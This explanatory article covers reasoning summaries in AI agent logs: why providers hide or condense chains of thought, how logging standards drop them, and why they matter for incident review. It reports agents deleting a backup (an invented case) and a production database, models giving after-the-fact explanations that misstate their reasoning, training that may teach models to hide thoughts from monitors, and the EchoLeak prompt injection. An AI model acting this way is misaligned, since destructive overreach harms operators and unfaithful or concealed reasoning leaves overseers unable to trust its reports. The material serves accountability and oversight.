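# Reasoning summaries in AI agent logs: why they are often omitted and how they help post-incident review

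## What a reasoning summary records

A reasoning summary is a short text that states the main content of the reasoning an AI model wrote before it answered or acted. These summaries matter most for AI agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. An agent can delete files, send email and move money. The organisation that runs the agent (the operator) normally keeps a log, which people check for an explanation when something goes wrong. The log often contains a fair account of what the agent did but little or nothing about why it did it.

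### Agents, tool calls and logs

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs software that turns some of that text into actions. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a tutorial for developers, shows one round of this with o4-mini, a model from April 2025. The developer's program sends the model a question about the weather in Paris and a description of a weather function that takes a latitude and a longitude. The model returns a tool call, which is a request to run a function, in this case with the coordinates of Paris. The program runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back, and the model then writes that it is 16.3°C. An agent repeats this loop until the task is finished, and it uses the same loop for harmless calls, such as fetching a temperature, and destructive ones, such as erasing a disk.

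The reply contained the tool call and a second item, of type "reasoning", with an identifier and an empty summary field. Before requesting the weather, the model had written a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, that the program never received. This trace can be much longer than the visible output. In the tutorial's joke example, 128 of the 148 tokens (word fragments) the same model produces are reasoning.

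What ends up in the log depends on what the operator's software receives and keeps. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) describe the raw record of a run as containing the agent's actions, its tool calls and their outputs, along with timestamps, call identifiers and intermediate states. In order, these make up the transcript of the run. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) also ask for the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's reasoning traces. They sort the possible causes of an incident into the design of the system, the circumstances it met, and errors in how the agent handled the task. Reasoning traces and the agent's actions are relevant to all three, whereas user prompts help only with the circumstances.

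Their case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant an email with hidden instructions could make it reveal confidential data. Public advisories describe the attack but don't establish whether the model failed to tell the attacker's instructions from the user's, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Either failure would cause the same leak, but an engineer would fix them differently.

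A log can be very good by other standards and still omit the agent's reasons. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five questions that an auditor must be able to answer: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The list doesn't include the agent's reasons, which is defensible for many purposes, since an auditor can establish that an agent broke a rule without knowing why. But the paper also shows that if a record omits a field on which a rule depends, nobody can tell from that record whether the agent followed the rule, however many events it contains. Similarly, a reviewer can't determine an agent's reasons from a log that has no field for them.

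### A deleted backup

In an invented example, a small company runs an agent that maintains its servers. One night the agent's task is to free at least 200 GB on a 1 TB data disk, which is 96% full, by removing files that nobody needs any more. It lists the largest folders, picks archive_old at 240 GB, opens a text file inside it, and reads a note there that the folder is obsolete. It then deletes the folder, which held the only backup of the company's customer database. The note was true when an employee wrote it more than a year earlier, but a colleague had since set the nightly backup job to write to the same folder.

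The deletion is a consequential action: a tool call that is hard to undo, or that affects people, money, data or systems outside the task. Without a reasoning summary, its log entry might look like this:

```
time       2026-05-12 02:14:07 UTC
run        maintenance-0417, step 9
tool       command line
command    rm -rf /data/archive_old
result     success, no output
disk use   96% before, 72% after
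reasoning  (empty)
```

Everything in the entry is correct. The earlier steps of the transcript add that the agent opened the note at step 7, though not whether the note made any difference. Here is the same entry with the last field filled in:

```
time       2026-05-12 02:14:07 UTC
run        maintenance-0417, step 9
tool       command line
command    rm -rf /data/archive_old
result     success, no output
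disk use   96% before, 72% after
reasoning  Goal: free at least 200 GB on the data disk.
           Evidence: the folder takes up 240 GB; a note
           inside it calls it obsolete.
           Rejected: compressing old logs, which would
           free only about 15 GB.
           Authority: the task says to remove files that
           nobody needs any more.
           Doubt: some files changed last night. Took them
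           for leftovers of an old scheduled job.
           Expected effect: 240 GB free, no running
           service affected.
```

Several questions now have at least the beginning of an answer:

- Did the agent choose the folder because of the note, or only because of its size?
- Did it notice that files in an "obsolete" folder had changed a few hours before, and what did it make of that?
- Did it consider that the folder might contain a backup?
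- Did it weigh anything reversible, such as moving the folder to another disk?
- Did it treat the task as permission to delete this folder, or did it act without asking itself whether it had permission?

Gaps in the summary are also informative, though they need careful interpretation. The summary mentions neither a backup nor a reversible option. These may not have come up in the reasoning, or the summary may have left them out.

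### What a useful summary contains

Published advice on logging supports four of the six items in the example, though the list is not a standard. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that the log tie each action to the task or instruction behind it, and so to a purpose that a human approved, which covers the goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers the alternatives and the evidence. Its guidance on auditability recommends that developers record how the agent broke its goal into parts, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. In the backup case, the retrieved information is the note, and the incident depended on how much weight the agent gave it.

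*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists the scope, validity period and delegation chain of the permissions in force at the time of the call. The system can log these without the model's help. A reasoning summary records the authority the agent relied on in its reasoning. In the example, the agent's account had the technical right to delete anything on the disk, but its reasoning relied on a sentence in the task about files that nobody needs. A reviewer wants both records because the fault may lie in a mismatch between the two.

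The agent's doubts and the effect it expected are also worth recording, although the logging lists in these two documents mention neither. A doubt that the agent raised and dismissed shows that the warning sign was visible at the time, and that the agent had the fact it needed but explained it away. A stated expectation gives the reviewer something to compare with the outcome. The expectation "No running service affected" was correct, but the agent was checking for the wrong kind of harm.

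### Four records that are easy to confuse

People who ask for "the agent's reasoning" may mean any of four texts. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) calls for "decision journals" that contain reasoning traces. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of trust and security management, asks for a rationale or justification with each logged action. These requests call for different texts with different writers, though they sound alike.

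| Record | Who writes it | When | From what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The agent's own model | Before the action and between tool calls | The task, the earlier steps and the tool results in the model's input |
| Reasoning summary | The provider's software; at Anthropic, a separate model | While the trace is forming, or after it | The trace |
| Stated rationale | The agent's own model | Just before the action | The same input as the action, and the trace if there is one |
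| After-the-fact explanation | The agent's own model, in reply to a question | After the action, often once the outcome is known | The question, and whatever part of the transcript the model still has |

The reasoning trace is the fullest of the four, but many operators cannot get it. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text. OpenAI also provides only summaries. The companies' reasons include concerns about misuse and safety. An operator who rents such a model therefore cannot keep a promise to log its reasoning traces.

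At Anthropic, one model does the reasoning and a different model writes the summary, which the reasoning model is never shown. This is easy to forget because a summary can read like the original reasoning. For example, a sample summary in OpenAI's tutorial is written in the first person and begins "I think the user is looking for a clear explanation".

A stated rationale is part of the agent's own output. Some Claude models write short progress updates between tool calls. In Anthropic's sample, the agent reports its finding that a piece of code never refreshes an expired token, then names the file it will edit as a result. The same page elsewhere calls the returned text "summary text", so the distinction between a rationale and a summary is not entirely clear. Operators can also instruct an agent to record its reasons. The agent in *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for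 Personalized Sleep Support* (2026) reviews a person's smartphone reminders and logs its decision and reasoning for each one. One author tried the system on their own data. The trial checked that the agent saved a record of every run, but not that the recorded reasons were the real ones.

Explanations that an agent gives after an incident attract the most attention, though they deserve the least trust. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and latest backups of PocketOS, a software company. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that the founder, Jeremy Crane, asked the agent to explain itself and received what he called a written confession, which included the words "I guessed instead of verifying". The agent may have guessed, but it wrote that sentence after the fact, for a questioner who already knew the database was gone, and the sentence would be just as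 plausible if something else had caused the deletion.

There is also a mechanical reason to doubt a model's later account of its reasoning. In OpenAI's tutorial, the reasoning from one turn drops out of the model's input when the next turn begins. If a model that works this way is asked the next morning why it acted, it must work from its actions, much as an outsider would, without its own reasoning trace. A model's explanation can be wrong even on simple tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a calculation with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

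Separate software can also write an account of a run, using only the log. Vineis and colleagues built a system that does this and distinguishes what the agent's behaviour treats as settled from the evidence in the log. It is meant to reconstruct behaviour, not to judge whether the agent was right. In the backup case, it would presumably report that the agent treated the folder as disposable and that a tool result, the note, supported this. The agent's dismissed doubt about last night's files would appear only if the agent had written it somewhere in the log.

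### From summary to trace, and from trace to cause

A summary is therefore secondhand evidence at best. *From Features to Actions* (2026) proposes storing each explanation in a "Minimal Explanation Packet", together with its context and signals of how reliable it is. A reasoning summary is reliable evidence of why the agent acted only if two links hold.

Summary accuracy is how closely a reasoning summary matches the content of the trace, without additions or important omissions. Faithfulness is how well the trace reflects what actually led the model to act.

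*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithfulness in terms of the prompt (P), the chain of thought (C) and the answer (A). In faithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer only through the chain of thought (P → C → A). In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer by a path that bypasses the chain of thought (P → A), so the chain of thought may look plausible without reflecting how the model reached the answer. Formally, faithfulness requires the conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) to be close to zero, which means that once the chain of thought is known, the prompt provides almost no further information about the answer. For an agent, the action takes the place of the answer.

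Barez and colleagues set four conditions for faithful reasoning. Each step must be causally relevant, so a step does not count if replacing it with its opposite would leave the answer unchanged. The conclusion must causally depend on the stated reasoning. Their example is a sum about a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, where someone has inserted the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" into the prompt. A model may copy the 32 into its working without mentioning where it came from. The reasoning must also be complete, which means it includes every critical cause, though not every internal computation. Finally, it should be sound by ordinary standards of logic. They call the four conditions jointly necessary but also say that soundness is not strictly required, since a model's actual reasoning can be bad. The looser reading is surely the right one for incident review, because an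 investigator hopes to find a trace that faithfully sets out a bad inference.

Either link can fail on its own. Suppose the agent's trace included reasoning about the files that had changed overnight, and this shaped its decision, but the summary left it out. The trace is faithful but the summary is inaccurate, and a reviewer would wrongly conclude that the agent never noticed the warning sign. Now suppose the summary reproduces the trace perfectly and both give the note as the reason, but the agent would have deleted the largest folder on the disk whether or not it contained a note. The trace is then unfaithful, and the company could correct its notes and still lose another folder.

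A stated rationale avoids the first of these failures because it isn't a condensed version of anything. It can still have the second, since what the agent writes before it acts may differ from what caused it to act.

The two links also need different checks. Anyone who has both texts can compare a summary with its trace, but when the model is rented, often only the provider has both. To find out whether the note caused the deletion, someone has to rerun the agent from the saved state without the note and see whether it still deletes the folder, because comparing the texts can't show this.

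## Why model providers hide or condense the reasoning

When an operator rents a model, the provider holds the reasoning trace and decides how much of it to share. In the second half of 2026, current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google normally return no readable reasoning to the operator's software unless the operator asks, and then they return a summary. The provider often also sends an encrypted copy of the reasoning that only the provider can decrypt. The companies justify this mostly by citing concerns about rivals and the public, which are much weaker reasons for withholding the reasoning from someone investigating a single deleted backup.

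### What an operator receives

OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, as of 22 November 2026, covers models up to GPT-6.2 Astra. A request that doesn't ask for a summary gets an answer and a count of the reasoning tokens. OpenAI charges for these tokens as output. Setting the `summary` parameter to `auto` adds the most detailed summary available for the model. Operators may have to verify their organisation with OpenAI before they can get summaries from the newest models.

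Anthropic has a `display` setting that works in a similar way. As of 25 November 2026, the default is `omitted` for Claude 5 and later models, and for a few older ones such as Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The alternative, `summarized`, returns a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic says omitting the reasoning lets the answer start arriving sooner, because the server has no reasoning text to send first. The customer pays for the full reasoning either way. Anthropic may also withhold parts of the reasoning for safety reasons, and these come back as separate blocks with no readable text.

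As of 24 June 2026, Google's *Gemini thinking* covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series. By default, the operator gets only the final output, and the `thinking_summaries` setting adds summaries. In Agent Studio, Google Cloud's web console, summaries are on by default. As of 26 August 2026, Google Cloud's *Thinking* page describes what Agent Studio displays as "the full thinking process" in one place and as a summary in another.

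| Provider and date | By default | On request | Encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 22 November 2026 | Answer and a count of reasoning tokens | Summary | Included when OpenAI doesn't store the conversation |
| Anthropic, 25 November 2026 | Answer and an empty reasoning block | Summary | Included in each reasoning block |
| Google, 24 June 2026 | Final output | Summary | Included in each reasoning step |

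Even a summary that the operator has requested sometimes comes back empty.

### How encrypted reasoning works

An agent that stops to call a tool needs its earlier reasoning when it resumes. In OpenAI's own tests, sending the reasoning back improved results on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, by about 3%. A provider that stores the conversation can look the reasoning up for itself. Otherwise the operator's software has to carry it from one request to the next, and encryption means that the software can carry it without being able to read it:

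1. The model reasons and requests a tool call.
2. The provider encrypts the reasoning and returns it along with the tool call.
3. The operator's software runs the tool, then sends back the result and the unopened block.
4. The provider decrypts the block and puts the reasoning back into the model's input, and the model continues.

McCanna describes such a block in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves a log of each session on the user's disk. McCanna looked there for the agent's reasoning and found a 600-character signature with no text. Anthropic calls the encrypted field a "signature" because its servers also use it to check that Claude produced the block.

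Some companies have an agreement with OpenAI that it will retain none of their data. For these customers, OpenAI decrypts the encrypted reasoning block in memory, uses it for the next response and discards it without writing anything to disk. After an incident, the only surviving copy of the trace may be the unreadable one in the operator's log, so an operator who deletes these blocks because they look like noise could be destroying evidence.

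The blocks also carry restrictions that affect anyone rerunning an agent. OpenAI removes reasoning when an organisation tries to reuse blocks that another organisation created. From GPT-6.2 on, it also removes reasoning if someone has edited or inserted anything earlier in the conversation, such as an old tool result. Anthropic runs a similar check on its newest models and may reject the whole request if it fails. Blocks from four of those models work only in the account that produced them or in a linked account. An outside investigator would therefore probably need to work inside the operator's account to resume a run with its original reasoning.

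The rule against editing also prevents one useful test of faithfulness. In the backup case, an investigator would keep the agent's reasoning fixed, change the note that called the folder obsolete, and see whether the agent still deleted the folder. But if the investigator edits the note, the provider drops the reasoning that came after it or rejects the request. The investigator can still run a simpler replay in which the agent reasons afresh from the edited note.

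### Open-weight models

None of this applies to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up the model). Operators can run these models on their own machines and save everything the models write. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how this works for gpt-oss, the company's open-weight models. The gpt-oss models write their reasoning to a separate channel called "analysis", which the operator's software receives in plain text. The data format has room for both the raw trace and a summary, so the operator can log both and compare them.

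To keep the reasoning, software has to save each trace as it arrives. OpenAI tells developers to drop old analysis messages from the model's input once the model has given a final answer, so software that logs only the current input would lose the reasoning at that point. The operator also has to run the model, protect the traces and do without the hosted models, which may be a serious loss on difficult tasks.

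### From o1 to summaries everywhere

The practice of hiding traces goes back at least to September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of its reasoning model o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that users would not see the raw chain of thought, citing user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the hidden trace for bad behaviour. ChatGPT users would see a summary written by a model. Developers who used o1 through the API saw less, and Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, complained on the day of the release that they had to pay for reasoning tokens they couldn't see.

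Anthropic was more open at first. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a page for customers who use Claude through Amazon, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models as returning summaries. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* distinguished the full reasoning, which counted towards a developer's token limit, from the summarised output. Anthropic's newer models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI initially showed developers nothing and now offers them a summary on request, so the two companies' practices are now much the same.

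According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, as of June 2026, developers whose conversations OpenAI didn't store had to request an encrypted copy of the reasoning with every call. By November, OpenAI sent it automatically. Google's Gemini 3 models check more strictly than earlier versions did that developers send the encrypted copies back, according to Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*.

### Rivals could train on the traces

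The commercial reason for hiding traces is to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. A rival could send a strong model thousands of hard problems, collect the reasoning and answers, and train its own model on them. Traces are more useful for this than answers alone because they contain the intermediate steps, including checks and abandoned attempts.

In 2024 OpenAI wrote only of "competitive advantage", which Willison took to mean stopping other companies from training on the reasoning. OpenAI now says this openly. It removes reasoning when a conversation moves to another organisation, another model family or a less capable model, and calls this one of its "safeguards against distillation". It presumably includes less capable models because they might be easier to trick into repeating the reasoning. Anthropic's models follow a partly similar pattern,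 in that Claude Fable 5.1 can read reasoning from Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 can't read Fable's. Anthropic says it summarises reasoning for the purpose of "preventing misuse", which could include copying.

The o1 announcement gives some idea of what a rival would want to copy. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems with one attempt each, against 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI credits large-scale training that taught the model to use its chain of thought well. These results are evidence that the skill is valuable, but they don't show that a rival could acquire it by reading traces, or that hiding the traces stops a rival who can still train on the answers and summaries. The companies' elaborate precautions suggest that they take the threat seriously, but they could be wrong about it, and they would have a commercial motive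 to be cautious in any case.

The copying argument is a weak objection to giving an investigator restricted access. Distillation needs large numbers of traces across many kinds of problem, whereas an investigator usually needs the reasoning from one run. For the deleted backup, nine steps would be enough. The provider could show them to a named person on its own premises, under a contract that forbids copying and training. The argument gets stronger if an incident involves a very large number of runs, or if the same outside firm handles many investigations and builds up an archive.

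### Traces may contain harmful or private material

A model's reasoning can include things it would leave out of an answer, such as part of a dangerous procedure it works through before deciding to refuse. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it did not want to make an "unaligned" chain of thought directly visible to users, and its gpt-oss guide warns developers that raw traces may contain harmful content. The warning has some weight because OpenAI can read its own models' traces, though it doesn't say how often they contain such content. OpenAI says that in its own products, a summariser model reviews the trace and keeps harmful content from being shown.

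An OpenAI summary is therefore filtered as well as shortened. If an agent reasoned about how to do damage and then did it, the filter is especially likely to remove that reasoning. Anthropic's safety-redacted blocks raise the same problem, although the reviewer can at least see that something is missing. Investigators need to read the same material that providers have good reason to keep from the public. Providers can manage the danger by choosing readers carefully and controlling what those readers can take away, as other institutions do with hazardous documents. Publication is harder, because a report that quotes the trace makes the material public.

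The privacy argument depends on whose information is at stake. OpenAI gives the developer's instructions to the model as an example of what a trace might reveal. A shop that runs a support agent therefore has a good reason to hide the raw reasoning from its customers, but this is a poor reason to hide it from the shop, which wrote the instructions. Much of the personal data in an agent's trace will also come from the task and the tool results, which are already in the operator's log.

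A reasoning trace may contain guesses about a person that appear nowhere else, such as a remark that a customer seems to be ill. An operator who keeps such traces has collected new and sensitive information, perhaps without meaning to, and needs rules about who can read it and how long to keep it. An outside investigator should follow the same rules, and may be able to work from a copy with the names removed. Privacy therefore justifies limiting what a reader sees, but not refusing access to everyone.

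### A trace on display may lose its value as evidence

OpenAI hides the trace partly to keep it informative. In the o1 announcement, it argues roughly that a faithful and legible chain of thought lets the company see what the model is thinking, and perhaps catch it manipulating a user. This works only if the model is free to express its thoughts in unaltered form, so OpenAI can't train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or please users. But without that training, the chain of thought may contain things OpenAI doesn't want users to see, so it hides the text.

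If customers could read every trace, some would find rude, alarming or embarrassing passages and complain. The company would then have a strong incentive to train the model not to write them. The model might learn to leave such thoughts out of the trace but still act on them, so the trace would look better and reveal less. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether training has this effect.

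The announcement isn't entirely consistent on this point. It also reports that OpenAI taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them, and that o1-preview gave safe answers to 93% of a set of difficult harmful prompts, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. So OpenAI did shape some of what the model writes in its chain of thought. There may be a real difference between teaching a model to think about a rule and punishing it whenever its thoughts look bad, but the announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI distinguishes the two.

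Summaries could in principle avoid the problem. The provider can make the summary presentable and leave the trace alone, so customers get something to read and the trace stays useful. The drawback is that customers then read the text that the provider is under pressure to make acceptable.

Of the reasons for withholding traces, this one gives an investigator the best case for access. A trace preserved for monitoring is useful only if somebody reads it, and a serious incident is an obvious time to do so. A confidential reader also creates much less pressure to shape the traces than millions of customers would, though some pressure would remain. If courts and regulators regularly relied on traces to assign blame, a provider would have a financial motive to train its models to write harmless-looking ones. A binding promise not to train on the content of traces would help if someone outside the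 company could check it.

### The operator's objection

Willison objected to the hidden tokens as a developer, calling it "a big step backwards" that he could run a complex prompt and not see key details of how the model had evaluated it. An agent's operator has a stronger reason to object. The company with the deleted backup has to explain the loss to its customers, decide whether to keep using the agent, and prevent another loss. But the best available record of why the agent acted belongs to the model provider, which has charged for producing it.

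The two companies may also dispute whether the operator's instructions were careless or the model dismissed a clear warning. The trace could help settle this, but the operator can't read it, and the provider, which can, has an interest in the result. If only the provider's staff examine the trace, the operator has to trust the other side's account.

In 2024, OpenAI conceded that hiding the trace "has disadvantages" and offered two partial remedies: summarizing the reasoning and teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from it in the answer. The second remedy suits a chatbot, whose answer can include an explanation. It does much less for an agent whose next output is a command to delete a folder, since the command has no room for reasons.

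Anthropic replies that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. That may well be enough for someone debugging a prompt, but in an investigation the decisive detail can be a single dismissed doubt, which may not count as a key idea. Researchers have measured how far summaries depart from traces, and their measurements are a better guide than either side's assurances.

Asking a model to repeat its reasoning may not get around the restriction. Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse requests that try to get their internal reasoning into the answer. These refusals are labeled "reasoning_extraction", and Anthropic directs developers to the summaries instead. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and most current Claude models do keep reasoning from earlier turns in their input by default, so a model asked the next morning why it deleted the folder may still have its trace to work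 from, if the conversation and its encrypted blocks are intact. An operator who wants a rationale in the log should probably ask for a brief reason for each action, and avoid wording that sounds like a demand for the whole chain of thought.

The remaining option is a private arrangement with the provider. McCanna reports that Anthropic will supply the full reasoning to customers with an enterprise agreement. Anthropic's documentation says that no display setting returns the raw text, which neither rules out such an arrangement nor confirms it. An operator whose agents can delete data or move money should ask about this before signing a contract. The contract would need to specify who may request decryption after an incident, how quickly the provider must respond, and whether an outside investigator may see the result.

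## Why summaries are missing from operators' logs

An operator's log can lack a summary even when the provider was willing to supply one. Several pieces of software stand between the model and the archive, and any of them can lose the text. Take the deleted backup again, and suppose that the model reasoned before it issued the command and that the provider could have summarised the reasoning. A reviewer who finds no reasons in the log may be looking at any of these failures:

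| What went wrong | What the log still contains |
|---|---|
| Nobody requested a summary | An empty reasoning item and, if the software logs its requests, a request without the summary setting |
| The provider returned an empty summary | The same empty item, but with a request that did ask |
| The logging software dropped it | The action, often with no reasoning item at all |
| A privacy filter removed it | A mask, a shortened text or a blank |
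| The retention period ran out | Nothing about the run |

### Nobody requested the summary

Reasoning summaries are normally off by default, so a developer who follows a basic example gets a working agent whose log doesn't include the reasons for its actions. People usually don't notice the omission until there is an incident.

Some developers also switch summaries off deliberately. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer asked what the summaries were for and said that reading so much text would leave no time for anything else. Another answered that they were for a product's users, who trusted it more when they could see its steps. Nobody can read every summary from a busy agent, but a reviewer needs only a few of them, months later, and can't know in advance which ones.

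Sometimes an action has no reasoning of its own. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a short JavaScript program that calls tools and passes results from one call to the next. OpenAI recommends it for work that doesn't need "fresh model judgment between each step". Suppose the maintenance agent had written a loop that deletes every large folder containing a note with the word "obsolete". The model would have reasoned once, before the loop started, and the loop would then have deleted perhaps a dozen folders without the model considering each one. To explain one of those deletions, a reviewer would need the program as well as the summary.

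### The summary came back empty

The first post in the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* includes a response from 4 July 2025 by o3, then one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The developer had requested a `detailed` summary. The model spent 512 tokens on reasoning and called a function, but the summary field contained an empty list. The developer estimated that this happened more than 90% of the time. Another developer was getting summaries for about a quarter of requests.

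These figures come from users who chose to post complaints, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem was overall. One developer noticed a more informative pattern, in which summaries usually appeared before a text answer but were usually missing directly before a tool call. This is a nuisance in a chat product, but in an agent's log it means there is no summary at the point where the agent acts. The developer wondered whether the reasoning before tool calls was too short to be worth summarising. That may explain some cases, but 512 tokens is several hundred words, which seems long enough to summarise.

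One contributor worked around empty summaries by having a second model write "fake" reasoning to display on screen. If such text gets into a log, it is worse than a blank because a reviewer cannot tell it from a real summary.

OpenAI's explanation changed over time. Staff first said the cause was probably a fault in the model's behaviour, which occurred more often in long conversations and when the model called tools. They said the company had rolled back the change behind it. Developers replied that the problem was still there. One developer posted the identifiers of two responses from August 2025, one by o3 with twelve empty summaries and one by the new GPT-5.

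Later in the same thread, a staff member posting as vc-openai called the omissions "known and expected under certain request conditions, particularly when tools is included". The staff member said OpenAI had improved the summaries for GPT-5 models and planned to do the same for o3. In the meantime, they said, developers would get summaries more reliably if they omitted the `tools` parameter. An agent's operator can't follow this advice, because the model needs tools to act.

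That reply came after 9 August 2025 and probably before mid-December, because it recommends GPT-5 Pro and doesn't mention GPT-5.2, whose first version is dated 11 December. A developer asked whether GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. By the end of January 2026, OpenAI had answered that GPT-5.2 would usually be more reliable but that "occasional (and expected)" empty summaries remained, again particularly with tools.

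Whether this still holds for the newest models is unclear. The guide to reasoning models that OpenAI had online in June 2026 explained how to request a summary, with neither a warning that it might be empty nor a promise that it wouldn't be. Developers have since reported other failures, which had nothing to do with tools:

- In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a developer reported that the `concise` setting had stopped producing summaries on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini in late March 2026, after working for weeks. The `auto` and `detailed` settings still worked. A forum responder reproduced the fault and passed it on to OpenAI.
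- In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that from 9 July 2026 it returned an empty HTML comment in place of each summary. After a fix, the comments disappeared but the summaries had shrunk to headings.

The Codex user gave GPT-5.6 Luna a puzzle about finding a counterfeit coin among twelve on both services, requesting detailed summaries each time. Codex returned headings such as "Analyzing second weighing outcomes for 12-coin puzzle", while the paid API returned paragraphs describing what the model was considering. This was one run on each service, with slightly different settings. Still, a heading such as "Freeing disk space" would not help the company that lost its backup.

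Summaries can go missing without triggering an alarm. In the March example, the response had the status "completed" and no error, although the model had used 302 reasoning tokens and the summary was empty. An operator can catch such cases by searching for tool calls with more than zero reasoning tokens and a blank summary. That check would miss the Codex placeholder, because the field contains an empty comment, so the software should also test for a minimum length. The share of the operator's own tool calls that fail these checks is a better guide to how often summaries are missing than a staff reply about older models.

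### The logging software left it out

Even when a summary arrives, the operator's software has to save it, and common practice is not to do so automatically. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines shared formats for monitoring data so that different companies' tools can read the same records. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation, such as calling a model or running a tool.

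OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* set out what a span should contain. Software must record the type of operation and should normally record the model's name, its settings and the number of tokens. The messages themselves are "opt-in", which means that software should leave them out unless the operator turns them on. So are the instructions to the model, the arguments of each tool call and its result. With the defaults, the span for the deleted backup would look roughly like this:

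```
operation   execute_tool
tool        command_line
call id     call_0417_09
start       2026-05-12 02:14:07 UTC
error       none
```

This entry omits the command as well as the reason. A reviewer could see that the agent ran something successfully at 02:14, but would have to look elsewhere to learn that it was a deletion.

The format does have a place for reasoning. The project's Python code includes a message part of type "reasoning" that holds text, and a summary could go there if the operator turns on message recording and the software fills in that part. By November 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* also listed a field for the number of reasoning tokens. An operator who records that number but no messages can see that the model used 350 tokens for reasoning before it deleted the folder, but can't see what the reasoning was.

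OpenTelemetry justifies the defaults by noting that instructions and messages are often large and sensitive, which can raise storage costs, create regulatory obligations, or require different access rules from ordinary operational data. For production systems with these problems, it recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the span. This also makes sense for reasoning summaries, though in April 2026 the project still planned to define a common way to write the reference.

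Sampling can also remove summaries, because monitoring systems often keep only a fraction of spans. That fraction is enough to measure average speed and error rates, but a system that keeps 1% at random has a 99% chance of losing the span for any particular deletion. OpenTelemetry recommends that software that uploads content do so whether or not the span is in the sample, so the summary might survive in the separate store with no span pointing to it.

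The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are still provisional. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software company TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release by 21 August.

A log viewer may not display a reasoning summary even when one was saved. In *Guidance Needed on Reasoning Models Integration for Phoenix*, a user of the tracing tool Phoenix describes saving a model's reasoning in a custom field and finding it only in the raw data. The formatted view of the messages didn't show it because Phoenix's conventions didn't include that field. Reviewers should check the raw record before reporting that an agent left no reasons, since anyone relying on the formatted view would have concluded that there were none.

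### What deployed agents show

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Ten provided detailed traces of their actions with visible chain-of-thought reasoning. Six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces, whereas reviewers usually have a record of actions without the reasoning. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached their usage limit.

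The figure of ten may overstate how much raw reasoning is available. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose providers return summaries, so some of what the index counts as chain of thought is presumably summary text.

Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents, demos and correspondence, without testing the agents, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. The information a product displays while it runs also differs from what an operator's archive keeps. The index therefore can't establish how many operators have reasons in their logs, but it shows that a buyer shouldn't assume the product provides them. For many of the 13 business agents in the index, it was unclear from public information whether a customer could even monitor individual runs. Some of these agents start automatically when an email arrives or a database changes, and nobody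 is watching when they act.

### Filters and expiry dates

OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, and allows software to filter or shorten them before storage. A cruder filter removes more of what a later reviewer needs. If a summary mentions that a named employee signed the note in the folder, a precise filter can mask only the name, but one that discards any text containing a name would also remove the agent's reason for the deletion.

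Shortening a summary can be just as damaging. In the filled-in log entry for the deleted backup, the agent's doubt about the files that changed overnight is the fifth of six items. A 250-character limit would keep the goal and the evidence but cut the text off before the doubt, and the result would still look complete.

Finally, the log may expire before anyone notices the harm. A company seldom looks for a backup until it needs one. Suppose the customer database fails on 1 December 2026, nearly seven months after the agent deleted the folder. The log entry would have expired in June under a 30-day retention period, or in mid-November under a six-month one. Lost backups, wrong payments and altered records can go unnoticed for a long time, so the retention period should depend on how long the harm might take to surface.

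### What keeping summaries would cost

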